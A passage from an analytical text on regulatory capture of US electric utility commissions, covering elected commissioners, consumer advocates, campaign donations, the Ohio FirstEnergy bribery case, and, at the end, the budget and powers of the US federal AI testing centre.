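An extra 1.9 percentage points is a large change when the usual chance of a cut is 5 per cent. Some of the other results are less certain. Fremeth and Holburn used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction and are easier to pass. Under the more common two-tailed test, only two results in the table would be significant at the 5 per cent level: experienced commissioners order more cuts, and increases in other states make another increase more likely.

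Rulings in other states may inform a commission, since about a quarter of the companies operated in several states and a commission can read what its neighbours' accountants found. But a commissioner who follows a neighbour's decision can also cite it if someone calls her ruling a mistake. Fremeth and Holburn mention this second possibility in terms of credibility and leave it for later work. It would fit Leaver's model quite well, since a precedent protects a weak commissioner's reputation.

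Commissioners with more years in office were tougher on utilities, which contradicts the theory of gradual capture that Posner criticised. If industries slowly took over their regulators, longer-serving commissioners should be softer. The result also agrees with Leaver's evidence against long-running collusion.

Experienced commissioners could instead have been captured by customers over the years. Fremeth and Holburn reasoned that experience would then lead to the most cuts where large industrial and commercial customers were strongest. They found the reverse, and suggest that experienced commissioners need less information from those customers. Experience also mattered more where one utility sold a larger share of the state's electricity. Capture by utilities should make commissioners less tough there, whereas having fewer other companies to compare the utility with should make their own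 knowledge more valuable. Both patterns were statistically clear over only part of the range.

Time in office is a weaker measure than the length of a term because it depends partly on what commissioners do. A governor who likes low prices may reappoint the commissioners who deliver them. Experience and price cuts would then be correlated even if commissioners had learned nothing, and political control would be the real cause. Fremeth and Holburn found that increases were less likely where the two parties were closely matched in the state legislature, so elected politicians apparently had some influence.

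Their data also show that commissions had moved far from the passivity Joskow described. There were 218 price cuts over the two decades, and cuts outnumbered increases in every year from 1996 to 2000. When interest rates had risen by 2.4 percentage points since a company's last review, its chance of an increase went up by 4.8 points. When they had fallen by the same amount, its chance of a cut went up by 3.7 points. Fremeth and Holburn see this as a modest advantage for utilities, but point out that a commission on a fixed budget may be slow to respond simply because it cannot afford another review. The advantage is less clear in proportional terms, because cuts were much rarer than increases to begin with.

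Following individual commissioners through a term could help distinguish learning from fear of criticism. As a commissioner's term goes on, she gains experience but has less time left in office. She should open more reviews towards the end if she is learning, and fewer if she fears for her reputation. Leaver proposed this test but left it to others. A researcher who found that commissioners opened fewer reviews in their last years would still have to separate fear of criticism from Hilton's job-seeking explanation, perhaps by looking at states that forbid commissioners to work for a utility afterwards.

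## Elected commissioners and publicly funded consumer advocates

A state can change whom its commissioners must listen to without changing the rest of the rate case. It can let voters rather than the governor choose the commissioners, or it can pay an advocate to argue for household customers. A few states do both and some do neither, so researchers can compare commissions' decisions under different rules.

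### One vote for many issues

In *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003), the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate explained why electing commissioners might favour consumers. Where a governor appoints the commissioners, a voter who dislikes her electricity bill can complain only through her vote for governor, which she also uses to express her views on taxes, schools and crime. Most voters care more about those other issues, so a governor loses few votes by appointing commissioners who please the utility. Direct election separates utility policy from those issues, because a candidate for the commission has little else to campaign on.

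Suppose 1,000 people vote for governor. One hundred of them work for the utility or own its shares, and they vote on electricity prices alone. The other 900 would like lower prices, but they choose a governor based on taxes and split evenly between the two candidates. A candidate who promises a commission friendly to the utility wins all of the first group, so she beats a rival who promises a strict one by 550 to 450. If the same people elect the commissioners directly, taxes are no longer an issue and the strict candidate wins by 900 to 100.

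The result of the governor's race depends on how few households put electricity first. If 250 of the 900 did, the candidate who promised a strict commission would win by 575 to 425, and it would no longer matter much who chose the commissioners.

In Besley and Coate's theory, parties respond to voters by nominating a candidate who favours consumers. Once in office, she may act on her own beliefs. The public choice account could then explain why the party nominated her, while the public spirit account explains her decisions in office. Elections do bring in different people. By Heern's count, elected commissioners were half as likely as appointed ones to have worked in the utility or fossil fuel industry.

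Besley and Coate tested the theory with data on the same states over many years and found lower household electricity prices where voters chose the commissioners. Other researchers had reached conflicting results, and Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006), in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*, still called the evidence on prices mixed. States that elect their commissioners differ from the others in many ways, which makes the two groups hard to compare. Few states ever switch, so comparisons of the same state before and after a switch rely on a handful of cases.

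Evidence on profits supports Besley and Coate. In *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013) estimated that elected commissions allowed shareholders a return about 2.6 percentage points lower than appointed commissions did. They adjusted for lasting differences between states, so this estimate also rests on the few states that switched between electing and appointing commissioners between 1980 and 2007.

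A cut of that size is not obviously good for customers. In the invented utility with 250,000 households, shareholders have put up $500 million and earn 9 per cent a year. If the commission took 2.6 points off, each household would save about $52 a year and shareholders would earn 6.4 per cent, when lenders to the same company earn 5 per cent and get paid first. Some shareholders would probably put their next dollar elsewhere. (Real companies had more room in those years. The average return that commissions allowed was 13.5 per cent, at a time of high interest rates.)

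Low prices could therefore mean that elected commissioners removed excess profit, or that they left too little money for new equipment. A commissioner faces the voters again within about six years, but a transformer can last for decades, so outages from underinvestment might come after she has left. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to compare investment and reliability, as well as prices, under the two kinds of commission.

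### Why legislatures created advocates

The 1970s oil shocks ended four decades of falling electricity costs. Holburn and Vanden Bergh report that by 1980 utilities were asking for about $11 billion in rate increases, more than ten times as much as in 1970. Customers could ask to take part in a rate case, but the commission could refuse, and households first had to raise money for a lawyer. Thirty-one state legislatures created independent consumer advocate offices between 1970 and 1995, with public funding and an automatic right to appear before the commission.

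Holburn and Vanden Bergh studied why some states created consumer advocates and others did not. They used the kind of analysis that Neufeld had applied to the creation of commissions, and estimated how likely a state without an advocate was to create one in each year. The table gives some of their results, with "well above average" meaning one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) above average.

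| Conditions in the state | Chance of creating an advocate that year |
|---|---|
| Average state, Democrats not in full control | 2.6% |
| Industry's share of electricity use well above average | 7.4% |
| Urban share of the population well above average | 7.8% |
| Commission staff well above average for the population | 1.0% |
| Democrats hold the governorship and legislature, with the weakest record of holding power | 20.0% |
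| Democrats hold both, with the strongest record of holding power | 0.7% |

The last two rows are the most surprising. Democrats were most likely to create consumer advocates when they had reason to expect defeat, and a Democratic government that felt safe was less likely to create one than an average non-Democratic government. Holburn and Vanden Bergh explain this as insurance. A government that may lose power wants an office that will keep arguing for consumers after the other party takes over, while a secure one can supervise the commission itself and change its mind later.

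This is hard to explain if politicians care only about winning, because a party out of office gets few votes for an advocate it created years before. Democrats may have believed in the policy or felt loyal to their supporters. But a government in a close race also needs votes immediately, and a promise to fight the electric company was presumably popular in 1979. Holburn and Vanden Bergh measured insecurity from past election results, which can't distinguish between these motives.

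They also separated the 15 states whose advocates represented households, and sometimes small businesses, from the 16 whose advocates represented every customer, including factories. Political insecurity mattered only for the first group, while a large industrial sector clearly predicted only the second. Stigler would have expected factories to get an advocate who also represented them, whereas households seem to have depended on politicians who wanted to protect them. But with more than a dozen factors used to explain only 31 new laws, a few states could change this result.

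### What the advocates changed

Consumer advocate offices are small. According to Fremeth and colleagues, the average office had 10 to 15 employees and a budget of $1 million to $2 million in 2009. An office cannot vote on a case, but it receives everything the utility files, and it can call its own witnesses and appeal the commission's order in court.

Fremeth and colleagues examined all 1,349 major rate reviews of US electric companies from 1980 to 2007. A company that expects opposition from an advocate may wait until its case is very strong before seeking a review, so comparing only completed reviews would make the advocate look weaker than it was. To account for this, they first estimated the chance that a review would happen, and then the return that the commission allowed when one did.

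In states with a consumer advocate, a company was 14 percentage points less likely to have a review in a given year, compared with an average chance of about 28 per cent. Commissions in those states also set the return to shareholders 0.45 percentage points lower. For an average company in 2007, the lower return meant $7.9 million less income a year, several times the cost of the advocate's office. Spread over all customers, the reduction saved a household $6.12 a year.

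Fewer reviews help households when costs are rising, because prices stay the same if the utility doesn't ask for a review. When costs are falling, households need a review to get lower prices, but advocates rarely manage to get one opened.

Advocates seem to have helped households more by shifting costs to other customers than by lowering utilities' returns. Between 1990 and 2007 the average household paid 1.38 times as much per unit of electricity as businesses did. In states with an advocate the ratio was 0.12 lower, which Fremeth and colleagues value at $42 a year for a household, about seven times the saving from lower returns. This estimate depends on the only three states that created advocates in those years, and Fremeth and colleagues advise caution.

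Legislatures that create advocates may also favour consumers in other ways, so returns in those states might have been low anyway. To account for this, Fremeth and colleagues used the presence of a state ombudsman, whose office investigates complaints about government and takes no part in rate cases, to predict which states would have a consumer advocate. They then measured how returns varied with that prediction. The estimated reduction in returns rose from 0.45 to 0.83 points.

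This method works only if ombudsmen have no connection with low returns except through consumer advocates. Fremeth and colleagues chose ombudsmen because states that have them may have a stronger pro-consumer "sentiment", but that sentiment could lower returns even without an advocate. The larger figure is therefore not clearly the better estimate. They also report that the method raises the effect on household prices to 0.44 points, but this looks like a mistake. Their coefficients give 0.44 for a company that makes 1 per cent of its sales to businesses, and almost no effect for the average company, which makes 64 per cent of its sales to them.

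The evidence that consumer advocates reduce utilities' returns is fairly good. An earlier study by Holburn and Spiller, which covered only the 1980s, also found a reduction, of 0.19 to 0.37 percentage points. The evidence that advocates shift costs from households to businesses is much weaker, although most of the money at stake would come from that shift.

### Persuasion or pressure

A consumer advocate can't offer commissioners campaign money or jobs. If commissioners still decide differently when one appears, the public spirit account can readily explain the difference as a result of what they learned.

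In 2006 Commonwealth Edison, the utility that serves Chicago, asked the Illinois commission for a return of 11 per cent. The Citizens Utility Board, which represents customers, hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for a much lower return. The commission's own staff recommended 10.19 per cent. The commissioners praised the Board's approach but did not adopt its figure. They allowed 10.045 per cent, less than their staff had recommended, so they were not simply deferring to the people they usually rely on.

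But an advocate can also make trouble for commissioners by appealing, complaining to the legislators who created it and talking to newspapers. The courts require a commissioner who finds the advocate's expert unconvincing to explain why, and it may be easier to cut the utility's allowed return by a few tenths of a percentage point. A second informed critic has a similar effect in Leaver's model.

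Fremeth and colleagues doubt that their results would hold in Britain, where the regulator has less obligation to answer an advocate's evidence in its decisions. Comparing the two countries could test how advocates influence regulators. If they do so by persuading, British advocates should do about as well as American ones, because an argument's quality doesn't depend on whether the regulator must answer it. If advocates succeed only where a court can force the commission to respond, pressure explains at least part of the American effect.

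The size of a commission's staff could provide another test of whether advocates influence commissions through facts or through the threat of an appeal. A commission with plenty of its own accountants should need an advocate's facts less, but the threat of an appeal should affect it just as much. Legislatures with large commissions were less likely to create advocates, which suggests that they saw commission staff and advocates as substitutes. But this result is only marginally significant, and Holburn and Vanden Bergh offer a second explanation, that large commissions were better at lobbying against a rival.

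Both explanations leave room for political control. A legislature that funds an advocate chooses whose evidence the commission will have to answer, though it does not tell the commission what to decide.

### Georgia's voters and the power bill

Households seldom notice the sums at stake in a single rate case, but Georgians did. According to *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights* (Swartz, 2026), the state's five commissioners, all Republicans, approved six increases in three years that together added $43 a month to an average household's bill. That is $516 a year, more than ten times the $40 at issue in the example of the invented utility.

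In November 2025 two Democrats, Peter Hubbard and Alicia Johnson, defeated Republican incumbents on Georgia's utility commission. Georgia had no race for governor that year, so the vote came close to the unbundled election that Besley and Coate describe, and observers called it a referendum on power bills. Hubbard's first term was for only one year, and on 3 November 2026 he won a full six-year term. Another Democrat, Shelia Edwards, took an open seat, which gave the party its first majority on the commission in more than 20 years. The Republican candidates lost even though Georgia Power had frozen its basic rates and lowered bills over the summer.

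The 2026 result is harder to interpret because Democrats won other statewide offices in Georgia on the same day. Voters angry with the president or with petrol prices may have chosen Democrats in every race.

Arizona's commission was also entirely Republican when two Democrats, Clara Pratte and Jonathon Hill, won both seats on the ballot, beating an incumbent, Kevin Thompson (KJZZ, *Democrats Jonathon Hill and Clara Pratte win seats on Arizona Corporation Commission*, 2026). *Democrats Just Regained a Say in Arizona's Power Bills* (Lange, 2026) reports that bills at the state's largest private electric company had risen 52 per cent in five years. Republicans still hold three of the five seats.

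Elsewhere Republicans did better. Nine states held commission elections in 2026, and Republicans won ten of the 15 seats and took one from a Democrat in Louisiana, according to Truthdig's *How the Blue Wave Hit Utility Commissions*. High bills alone evidently do not decide these elections, since Republicans kept both seats in Alabama, where poor households spend almost a quarter of their income on electricity and gas (Gomes 2026, *AL ratepayers feel energy costs as national groups claim midterm wins*).

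Party affiliation is also a poor predictor of what the new commissioners will do. Fremeth and colleagues found that between 1980 and 2007, all-Democratic commissions allowed returns about 0.3 points higher than commissions with no Democrats. They suggest that Democrats may have wanted more investment to support regional growth. Georgia's new members campaigned on lower bills, but Edwards does not take office until January 2027, and a scholar interviewed in Fox 5 Atlanta's *Democrats win Georgia utility board seats after data center backlash* expects some effects to take years.

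### Who pays for a data centre's power supply

Georgia and Arizona had more data-centre construction than any of the other seven states that voted. Companies build data centres largely to train and run AI models, and many voters blame the centres for rising bills. Heern told Inside Climate News, where Truthdig's article first appeared, that data centres "definitely played a role" in the Democrats' success in both states.

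Whether a data centre raises household bills depends on its contract with the utility. Suppose the invented utility spends $200 million on lines and substations to serve a data centre. At a 7 per cent return, with the cost spread over 40 years, that adds $19 million to allowed revenue in the first year. If the data centre pays more than $19 million, it helps to pay for the rest of the network and other bills can fall. If it closes once the lines and substations are built, and the contract doesn't require it to keep paying, the commission may charge the $19 million to the remaining customers, or $76 a household.

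Commissions have begun to address this risk. In January 2025 the Georgia commission, then still entirely Republican, adopted a rule that lets Georgia Power set special terms for new customers that need more than 100 megawatts. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio ordered AEP Ohio, a utility in the Columbus area, to charge large new data centres for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. In the example, a similar rule would cut what households might have to cover from $76 to about $11. Some risk would remain because the utility would still have $140 million of the equipment to pay off after 12 years.

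Fear of losing an election cannot be the only reason commissions protect households from these costs. Ohio's governor appoints its commissioners, and Georgia adopted its rule ten months before voters removed any commissioners. Utilities and factories don't want to pay these costs either, and a commissioner can recognize without any threat that customers should pay the costs they cause.

The voters may not have known about such rules, or may not have trusted them. In August 2026 Georgia Power announced that it would supply a 3,200-megawatt OpenAI data centre in Savannah, and said the deal would take $15 a month off a typical bill. The company would not explain how, and the available copy of the contract is heavily redacted (Sanders, 2026, *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait*). In Arizona, Thompson, who acknowledged that his consulting firm had a data centre as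 a client, said that his commission had shielded customers from data-centre costs. Households could not check his claim or Georgia Power's for themselves.

Gormley's theory would not have predicted a revolt over an issue that is both technical and divisive. Campaigners avoided the technical question by making a simple demand, that data centres should pay their own costs or stop building. This demand is easier to campaign on than to carry out, since even Hill, who supports a moratorium on data centres, concedes that the Arizona commission might not have the power to impose one.

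### Votes and organisation

The Georgia result shows that Stigler's scattered customers can win when the stake grows to hundreds of dollars a year and they can express their views on a separate ballot. But they had help from climate groups, which raised more than $2 million for Hubbard, Edwards and other Democratic candidates, while industry-friendly groups spent more than $3 million to support Edwards's opponent, Swartz reports. Nationally, environmental groups told Gomes that they had spent over $125 million to reach swing voters worried about their bills.

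The public choice account can therefore describe the election as a contest between two organised interests, in which households supplied the votes. The climate groups told voters that fossil fuels were driving up bills, but they also want utilities to build fewer gas-fired plants. If cleaner power costs more in some case before the commission, Georgia's new majority will have to choose between the households that elected it and the groups that paid for its campaign, and that choice would be better evidence of its loyalties than the election was.

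The two Republicans who remain on the Georgia commission are a better test of voter pressure, because they saw their colleagues lose while their own beliefs presumably stayed the same. If they start to vote against Georgia Power's requests, the most likely reason is fear of the voters, although new evidence or arguments from the Democrats could also persuade them. There is little sign of such a shift so far, as the commission approved the large gas programme after the 2025 defeats.

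In 2026 electricity bills also became an issue in elections for governor. Democrats took the office from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, and all three winners had promised to pause or restrict data centres, according to Scripps News' *Voters elected governors to curb data centers* (2026). The governors of Texas and Ohio appoint their states' utility commissioners. If enough voters chose a governor for her position on electricity, appointed commissions will feel the same pressure as elected ones, as in the example where 250 households put their bills first. It is impossible to tell how many did, because the poll that found more than eight in ten voters worried about costs asked about petrol, groceries, utilities and health care in a single question.

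Politicians can also respond to angry voters by changing the rules. The law that enlarged Alabama's commission in 2026 also froze basic electricity rates through 2029. Supporters said it would ease frustration over bills, and it may do so while the freeze lasts. But the law also gives the governor's appointees a four-to-three majority, so Alabamians who oppose a rate increase after the freeze will have to direct their objections mainly to the governor.

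## Utility money: campaign contributions after 2005 and the Ohio bribery case

Electric utilities gave $115 million to candidates and parties in state elections during the 2018 cycle, according to *Power Play* (Van Orden 2023), a working paper on what such money buys. The effect of donations is hard to measure because companies tend to give to politicians who already like them. A governor who takes a utility's donation and then appoints lenient commissioners might have appointed the same people without it. To isolate the effect, a researcher needs a case in which donations changed for reasons unrelated to the politicians' views. Congress created something close to this when it repealed a 1935 law in 2005.

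### A ban that ended in thirty states

Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in 1935 to break up the 19 holding companies that owned 90 per cent of the electricity industry. Holding companies that kept utilities in scattered territories had to accept federal supervision, while those that stayed within one state or a compact region were exempt. A little-known clause also barred the supervised companies from giving corporate money to any candidate or party, even in state and local elections.

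Utilities lobbied for repeal for decades because they wanted the freedom to merge. The official reports and newspaper articles that Van Orden checked discussed mergers but not donations. After the repeal, only state law governed company donations, which thirty states allowed and twenty did not. Most of these state rules had hardly changed since the 1970s, so states had not chosen them with the repeal in mind, and the repeal therefore resembles an experiment.

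Utilities could already donate through political action committees, which collect money from employees and shareholders, and this remained legal in every state. The repeal let them also donate the company's own money.

Van Orden studied 85 utilities from the supervised groups between 2000 and 2015. He compared how the return on equity, the part of the allowed rate of return that goes to shareholders, changed in the thirty states and in the twenty. Suppose the average return fell from 11 to 10.6 per cent in the thirty states and from 11 to 10.2 per cent in the twenty. Lower interest rates could explain why returns fell in both groups, but not why they fell 0.4 points less in the thirty states.

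Those figures are invented, but Van Orden also found a difference of 0.4 points. The two groups of states had allowed similar returns before the repeal. From 2006, the thirty states allowed relatively higher returns every year, and the difference was statistically significant in most years. For a utility with $2 billion of invested capital, half of it from shareholders, the extra return is worth about $4 million a year. For the invented utility with 250,000 households, it would be $2 million a year, or $8 per household. This increase in returns is almost as large as the reduction that Fremeth and colleagues attributed to consumer advocates.

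Donations rose by about $46,000 a year per company relative to the twenty states, which more than doubled them. Van Orden then looked for the conditions under which donations and returns rose most:

| Condition in the thirty states | Extra donations a year | Effect on return on equity |
|---|---|---|
| State sets no limit on company donations | $64,000 | Higher |
| State caps company donations | $16,000 | No clear effect |
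| Legislature has a say in choosing commissioners | $64,000 | 0.5 points higher |
| Legislature has no say | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Governor is a Democrat | More in years when the commission sets a new return | Higher |
| Governor is a Republican | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The pattern suggests that the money had its effect through the politicians who choose commissioners. Utilities gave money directly to commissioners in only two states, Louisiana and Oklahoma, for a total of $102,274 over 16 years. The rows about the legislature are the most convincing, because the difference in returns between them is statistically significant, while the difference between capped and unlimited states is not.

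The timing counts against the public spirit account, which predicts no change while the same people decide, because most of the commissioners who set returns in 2006 had probably been in office before the repeal. But the speed of the change also casts a little doubt on donations as the cause. Most politicians who won with the new money in November 2006 took office in 2007, so any influence in 2006 had to come through politicians already in office who had received donations or hoped for them.

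### Doubts about a very good bargain

The repeal also set off a wave of mergers, and a commission might allow a higher return to a utility with a riskier new owner. To check whether this explained the gap, Van Orden compared utilities that had the same parent company but operated in different states, and the gap remained. Utilities in the thirty states were also no more likely than others to change owners or to have a rate case.

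The exempt companies provide another check, because the 1935 law had never stopped them from donating. If something other than the repeal had made commissions in the thirty states more generous after 2005, exempt utilities there should have gained too, and they did not. This supports Van Orden's argument that the repeal mattered. But exempt companies in the thirty states also increased their donations after 2005, relative to those in the twenty, and got no higher returns for it. Van Orden suggests that they were responding to their competitors or to a change in the political climate, so part of the rise in donations may have had nothing to do with the repeal. The exempt companies were smaller on average, so the comparison is imperfect.

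His explanation for the result under Democratic governors is also doubtful. He assumes Democrats started out slightly less friendly to utilities, so utilities had more to gain by winning them over. But Fremeth and colleagues found that all-Democratic commissions allowed higher returns than commissions with no Democrats.

If $46,000 a year bought $4 million, each dollar earned about $87. It is hard to see why utilities in states without limits didn't give far more, or why factories, which pay part of the higher return, didn't outbid them. One possible explanation is that the recorded donations are only part of the money. Van Orden used public campaign finance reports, which would miss payments through groups that don't have to name their donors.

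Van Orden cites two studies that reached different conclusions from his. One found no link between states' campaign finance laws and utilities' returns, though it did not account for the 1935 ban. The other found no evidence that insurance companies benefited from looser donation rules. He released his own paper as a draft for submission to a journal, before peer review.

If a utility needed a higher return, granting it was not capture. In an earlier version of the study, *Easing Restrictions to Corporate Influence*, Van Orden reported that utilities in the thirty states also invested more, but he found no gain in reliability or efficiency for their customers. This makes it less likely that the commissions were correcting returns that had been too low. But the benefits of some new equipment may take longer to appear than the period he studied.

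### FirstEnergy and House Bill 6

FirstEnergy, based in Akron, owned three of Ohio's electric utilities and had an affiliate with two ageing nuclear plants. In July 2019 Ohio enacted House Bill 6, a rescue worth about $1 billion to the plants. Power Magazine called its passage "abrupt". In Stigler's terms the rescue was a direct subsidy, and because it came from the legislature, no utility commission had to decide that customers should pay it.

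FirstEnergy had spent about $60 million to get and keep the law. According to Fortune (2024), federal prosecutors say the money helped elect candidates chosen by Larry Householder, a Republican legislator, and then make him speaker of the Ohio House in January 2019. He pushed the bill through. Prosecutors say $38 million went to a campaign to keep a repeal referendum off the ballot.

The company sent the money through non-profit groups that do not have to disclose their donors. In a public statement, FirstEnergy (2021) admitted using them to conceal payments "for the benefit of public officials and in return for official action". It made the statement under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend a charge while a company meets certain conditions. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *FirstEnergy deferred prosecution agreement*, the company agreed to pay $230 million and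 accepted the prosecutors' statement of facts as true.

In 2023 a federal jury convicted Householder of racketeering, along with Matt Borges, a lobbyist and former chair of the state Republican Party. Householder received 20 years and Borges five. Two other operatives pleaded guilty. Householder was still contesting his sentence at the US Supreme Court in February 2026, according to The Independent's *Trial of ex-FirstEnergy executives charged in $60M Ohio bribery scheme*, and he also faces state charges.

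Legislators repealed the nuclear subsidy in 2021. But House Bill 6 also subsidised two coal plants, and customers paid that subsidy until mid-2025, according to News 5 Cleveland's *FirstEnergy public corruption trial begins*. The coal subsidy mainly benefited three rival power companies, although FirstEnergy had paid for the campaign.

### The payment to the chairman

The charge that FirstEnergy captured the utility commission depends on Sam Randazzo, a veteran utility lawyer and lobbyist, not on the conviction of Householder, who was a legislator. On 18 December 2018 two FirstEnergy executives, Chuck Jones and Michael Dowling, had dinner with Mike DeWine, the governor-elect, and then visited Randazzo at home. A lobbyist who also advised DeWine's campaign had coached them on how to press for their preferred commission chairman and warned them not to mention the visit.

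That day Randazzo texted Dowling a list of sums for the years 2019 to 2024, totaling $4,333,333. The next day Jones promised to get it "paid in full, no discount". The company paid in early January, and DeWine soon appointed Randazzo to chair the commission. DeWine says he did not know about Randazzo's consulting arrangement with the company, and nobody has accused him of wrongdoing.

Prosecutors say that the money was a bribe, and that Randazzo helped draft House Bill 6 and did other favours for FirstEnergy. The company also wanted to delay a review of its rates. Van Orden, citing a court document, sees this as an attempt to keep the rates high.

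Lawyers for Jones and Dowling say the payment settled an older agreement with industrial customers Randazzo represented, and that Randazzo stole the money. Randazzo pleaded not guilty and died by suicide in 2024. The Associated Press' *Jury can’t reach verdict in corruption trial of 2 ex-FirstEnergy executives* (2026) reports that the jury in the executives' state trial could not reach a verdict after more than eight days. In June 2026 a grand jury indicted them again, on 22 felony counts between them, according to WVXU's *Former FirstEnergy executives indicted again on public corruption charges after mistrial* (2026). Both men also face federal charges.

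| Claim | Who accepts or disputes it |
|---|---|
| FirstEnergy paid about $60 million in a scheme to obtain House Bill 6 | The company admitted it, and a jury convicted Householder |
| FirstEnergy paid Randazzo $4.3 million before he became chairman | Prosecutors and the executives' lawyers agree |
| The $4.3 million was a bribe | The company admitted it; Jones and Dowling deny it, and their first jury could not agree |

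FirstEnergy's admission is strong evidence, but it also spared the company a prosecution, and it does not establish what Jones or Dowling intended. Even if the payment was a bribe, Randazzo had only one of five votes, so he needed two colleagues for any majority, and they may have voted in good faith.

### What the commission missed

In 2016 the Ohio commission, PUCO, let FirstEnergy's utilities add a charge to bills to modernise their local networks, which they collected from 2017 to 2019. In November 2025, five years after Householder's arrest, PUCO (2025) found that the companies could not show they had spent the money as ordered and that they had used it to subsidise the affiliate that owned power plants. State law forbids a monopoly to support a competitive business in this way. The commission had not made sure that the utilities spent the money on their networks.

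PUCO also penalised the companies for a 2013 consulting agreement and for hiding a side deal with Industrial Energy Users-Ohio in a 2015 case. News From The States connects both penalties to payments that began in 2013 to Randazzo, who represented the group's members. The utility had secretly made a deal with a group that represented factories, usually its strongest opponents in a rate case.

The orders totaled $250.7 million. The largest part was $180 million for customers, three times what FirstEnergy had spent on House Bill 6. The state's consumer advocate had pushed for $544 million, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and argued that customers should get back everything they paid under the 2016 charge, about $460 million, with interest.

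A settlement soon replaced these orders. Under it, the companies pay customers $249 million in restitution, according to News 5 Cleveland's *PUCO approves settlement returning $249 million to FirstEnergy customers*. They also pay $20 million for low-income households, about $13 million in refunds and interest, and $5 million to an association of competing suppliers. The commission dropped the civil penalties and sent more of the money to customers. The settlement was unopposed, according to PUCO's January 2026 notice *Resolutions you can stick to*.

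With the federal penalty, these sums total more than eight times what FirstEnergy spent on the campaign for the law. Bribery was a bad investment once prosecutors discovered it, a risk that legal donations do not carry.

Proof that one utility bought political favours doesn't show how many others do. Prosecutors had unusually good evidence, including the text messages, and a more careful company might have left none. But this was reportedly the largest corruption scheme in Ohio's history, so it is a poor guide to ordinary dealings between utilities and politicians. It is also hard to decide what to count. Michael Benza, a criminal law professor interviewed by News 5 Cleveland, called the line between legitimate political activity and bribery "very, very fuzzy". The donations in Van Orden's study were legal, even if some had the same purpose.

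### Deference without payment

Scott Hempling, a lawyer who advises utility commissions, thinks bribery is the wrong place to look for capture. In *Regulatory Capture* (2014), he describes a state where the electric utility kept resisting the commission's orders, often with groundless legal arguments. When he raised the possibility of letting other companies compete for some of the utility's work, the commission answered, "If we tried that, we'd all lose our jobs." Hawaii, Maine, Oregon and Vermont had already given their utilities' energy-efficiency programmes to independent organisations.

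He mentions no donation, job offer or threat. The commissioners gave up their best means of disciplining the company because they expected to be punished for using it. Public choice theory predicts this behavior, and the remark is unusual evidence for it because regulators seldom admit to such a motive. Hempling adds that commissions routinely approve a change of owner when the utility itself proposes one, without fearing for their jobs.

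The fear has some basis. Van Orden reports that Florida's legislature, whose members receive millions of dollars from utilities, limited the tenure of the state's consumer advocate and made him seek renomination. A former business lobbyist replaced him and helped settle the largest rate increase in the history of Florida Power & Light, the state's main utility. Van Orden attributes this to the utilities' influence, although legislators can have other reasons for limiting a term. Any official who saw this happen could conclude that opposing utilities might endanger her job, even if no utility contacted her.

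Hempling defines capture as an attitude in which a regulator is persuaded by who is speaking rather than by the merits of the argument. He classes bribes, promised jobs and threats to deny reappointment as corruption. His first example is awkward under this distinction, because he calls it capture when commissioners feared losing their jobs but would call it corruption if someone had told them they would. His definition also requires no effort by the industry, so it covers cases that the stricter definition leaves out.

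Some of the deference he describes comes from ordinary procedure. A utility's request often starts legal deadlines, so the commission's staff work on it and put off the commission's own projects. The company also decides how to present the issue. It might describe a merger that would raise its profits as a way to improve efficiency, which may be partly true. Hempling also observes that "politics punishes errors of omission less than errors of commission", which is close to Leaver's explanation for why commissioners leave prices alone.

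He is just as critical of NARUC's view that commissioners have a duty to act like judges and balance the parties' interests. He argues that the midpoint between two private interests is only a third private interest. In a California case that Van Orden cites, Pacific Gas and Electric asked for a return on equity of 12 per cent, the consumer advocate proposed 8.49, and the commission allowed 10.25, almost exactly halfway. The commissioners may have thought 10.25 was right. But if they usually split the difference, a utility can gain by asking for more, even if no commissioner favors it.

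Hempling's stories come from his own practice, and he doesn't name the states, so readers can't check them or tell how common such cases are. In his second story, a state legislator criticized a commission for failing to punish a utility for frequent outages, one of which had cost residents hundreds of millions of dollars. Hempling suggested giving the commission more staff and better salaries, and thought it would be worth spending 5 per cent of that loss to halve the risk of another. The legislator replied that nobody wanted to spend more, and that it would be useless anyway because the commissioners were captured. Kelman had warned that cynicism about officials could be self-fulfilling, and here it gave a legislator a reason to leave the commission too weak to stand up to the company.

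## The US federal AI testing centre, 2023 to 2026

Since November 2023 the US Commerce Department has had a small unit that tests advanced AI models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. The unit began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

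Unlike a utility commission, the centre has no power to give orders, so it can't demand a model, forbid a release or make a company fix a fault. It tests models by agreement with the companies that make them, which include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the government or at the companies is legally required to listen to it. The centre can therefore influence events only by persuading officials who have power or by publishing its findings. Most of the disputes in its history have been about who gets to see those findings.

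Congress gave the centre $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts this year's funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (8 November 2026) puts the $10 million at about one-eighth of the budget of the UK AI Security Institute, the closest foreign counterpart. Transformer says the UK institute has almost six times the centre's funding, so both estimates imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

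The centre's budget stayed the same when Trump succeeded Biden, so the change of president cannot explain why the budget is small. The small budget makes hiring hard. Michael Kratsios, Trump's top science official, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts the centre needs could easily earn more at private companies. Some have joined anyway, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment (making models behave as intended) and now heads AI safety at the centre. The public spirit account can explain why such people accept lower pay, although a few years in government may also raise their later earnings.

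### A withheld study and a published one

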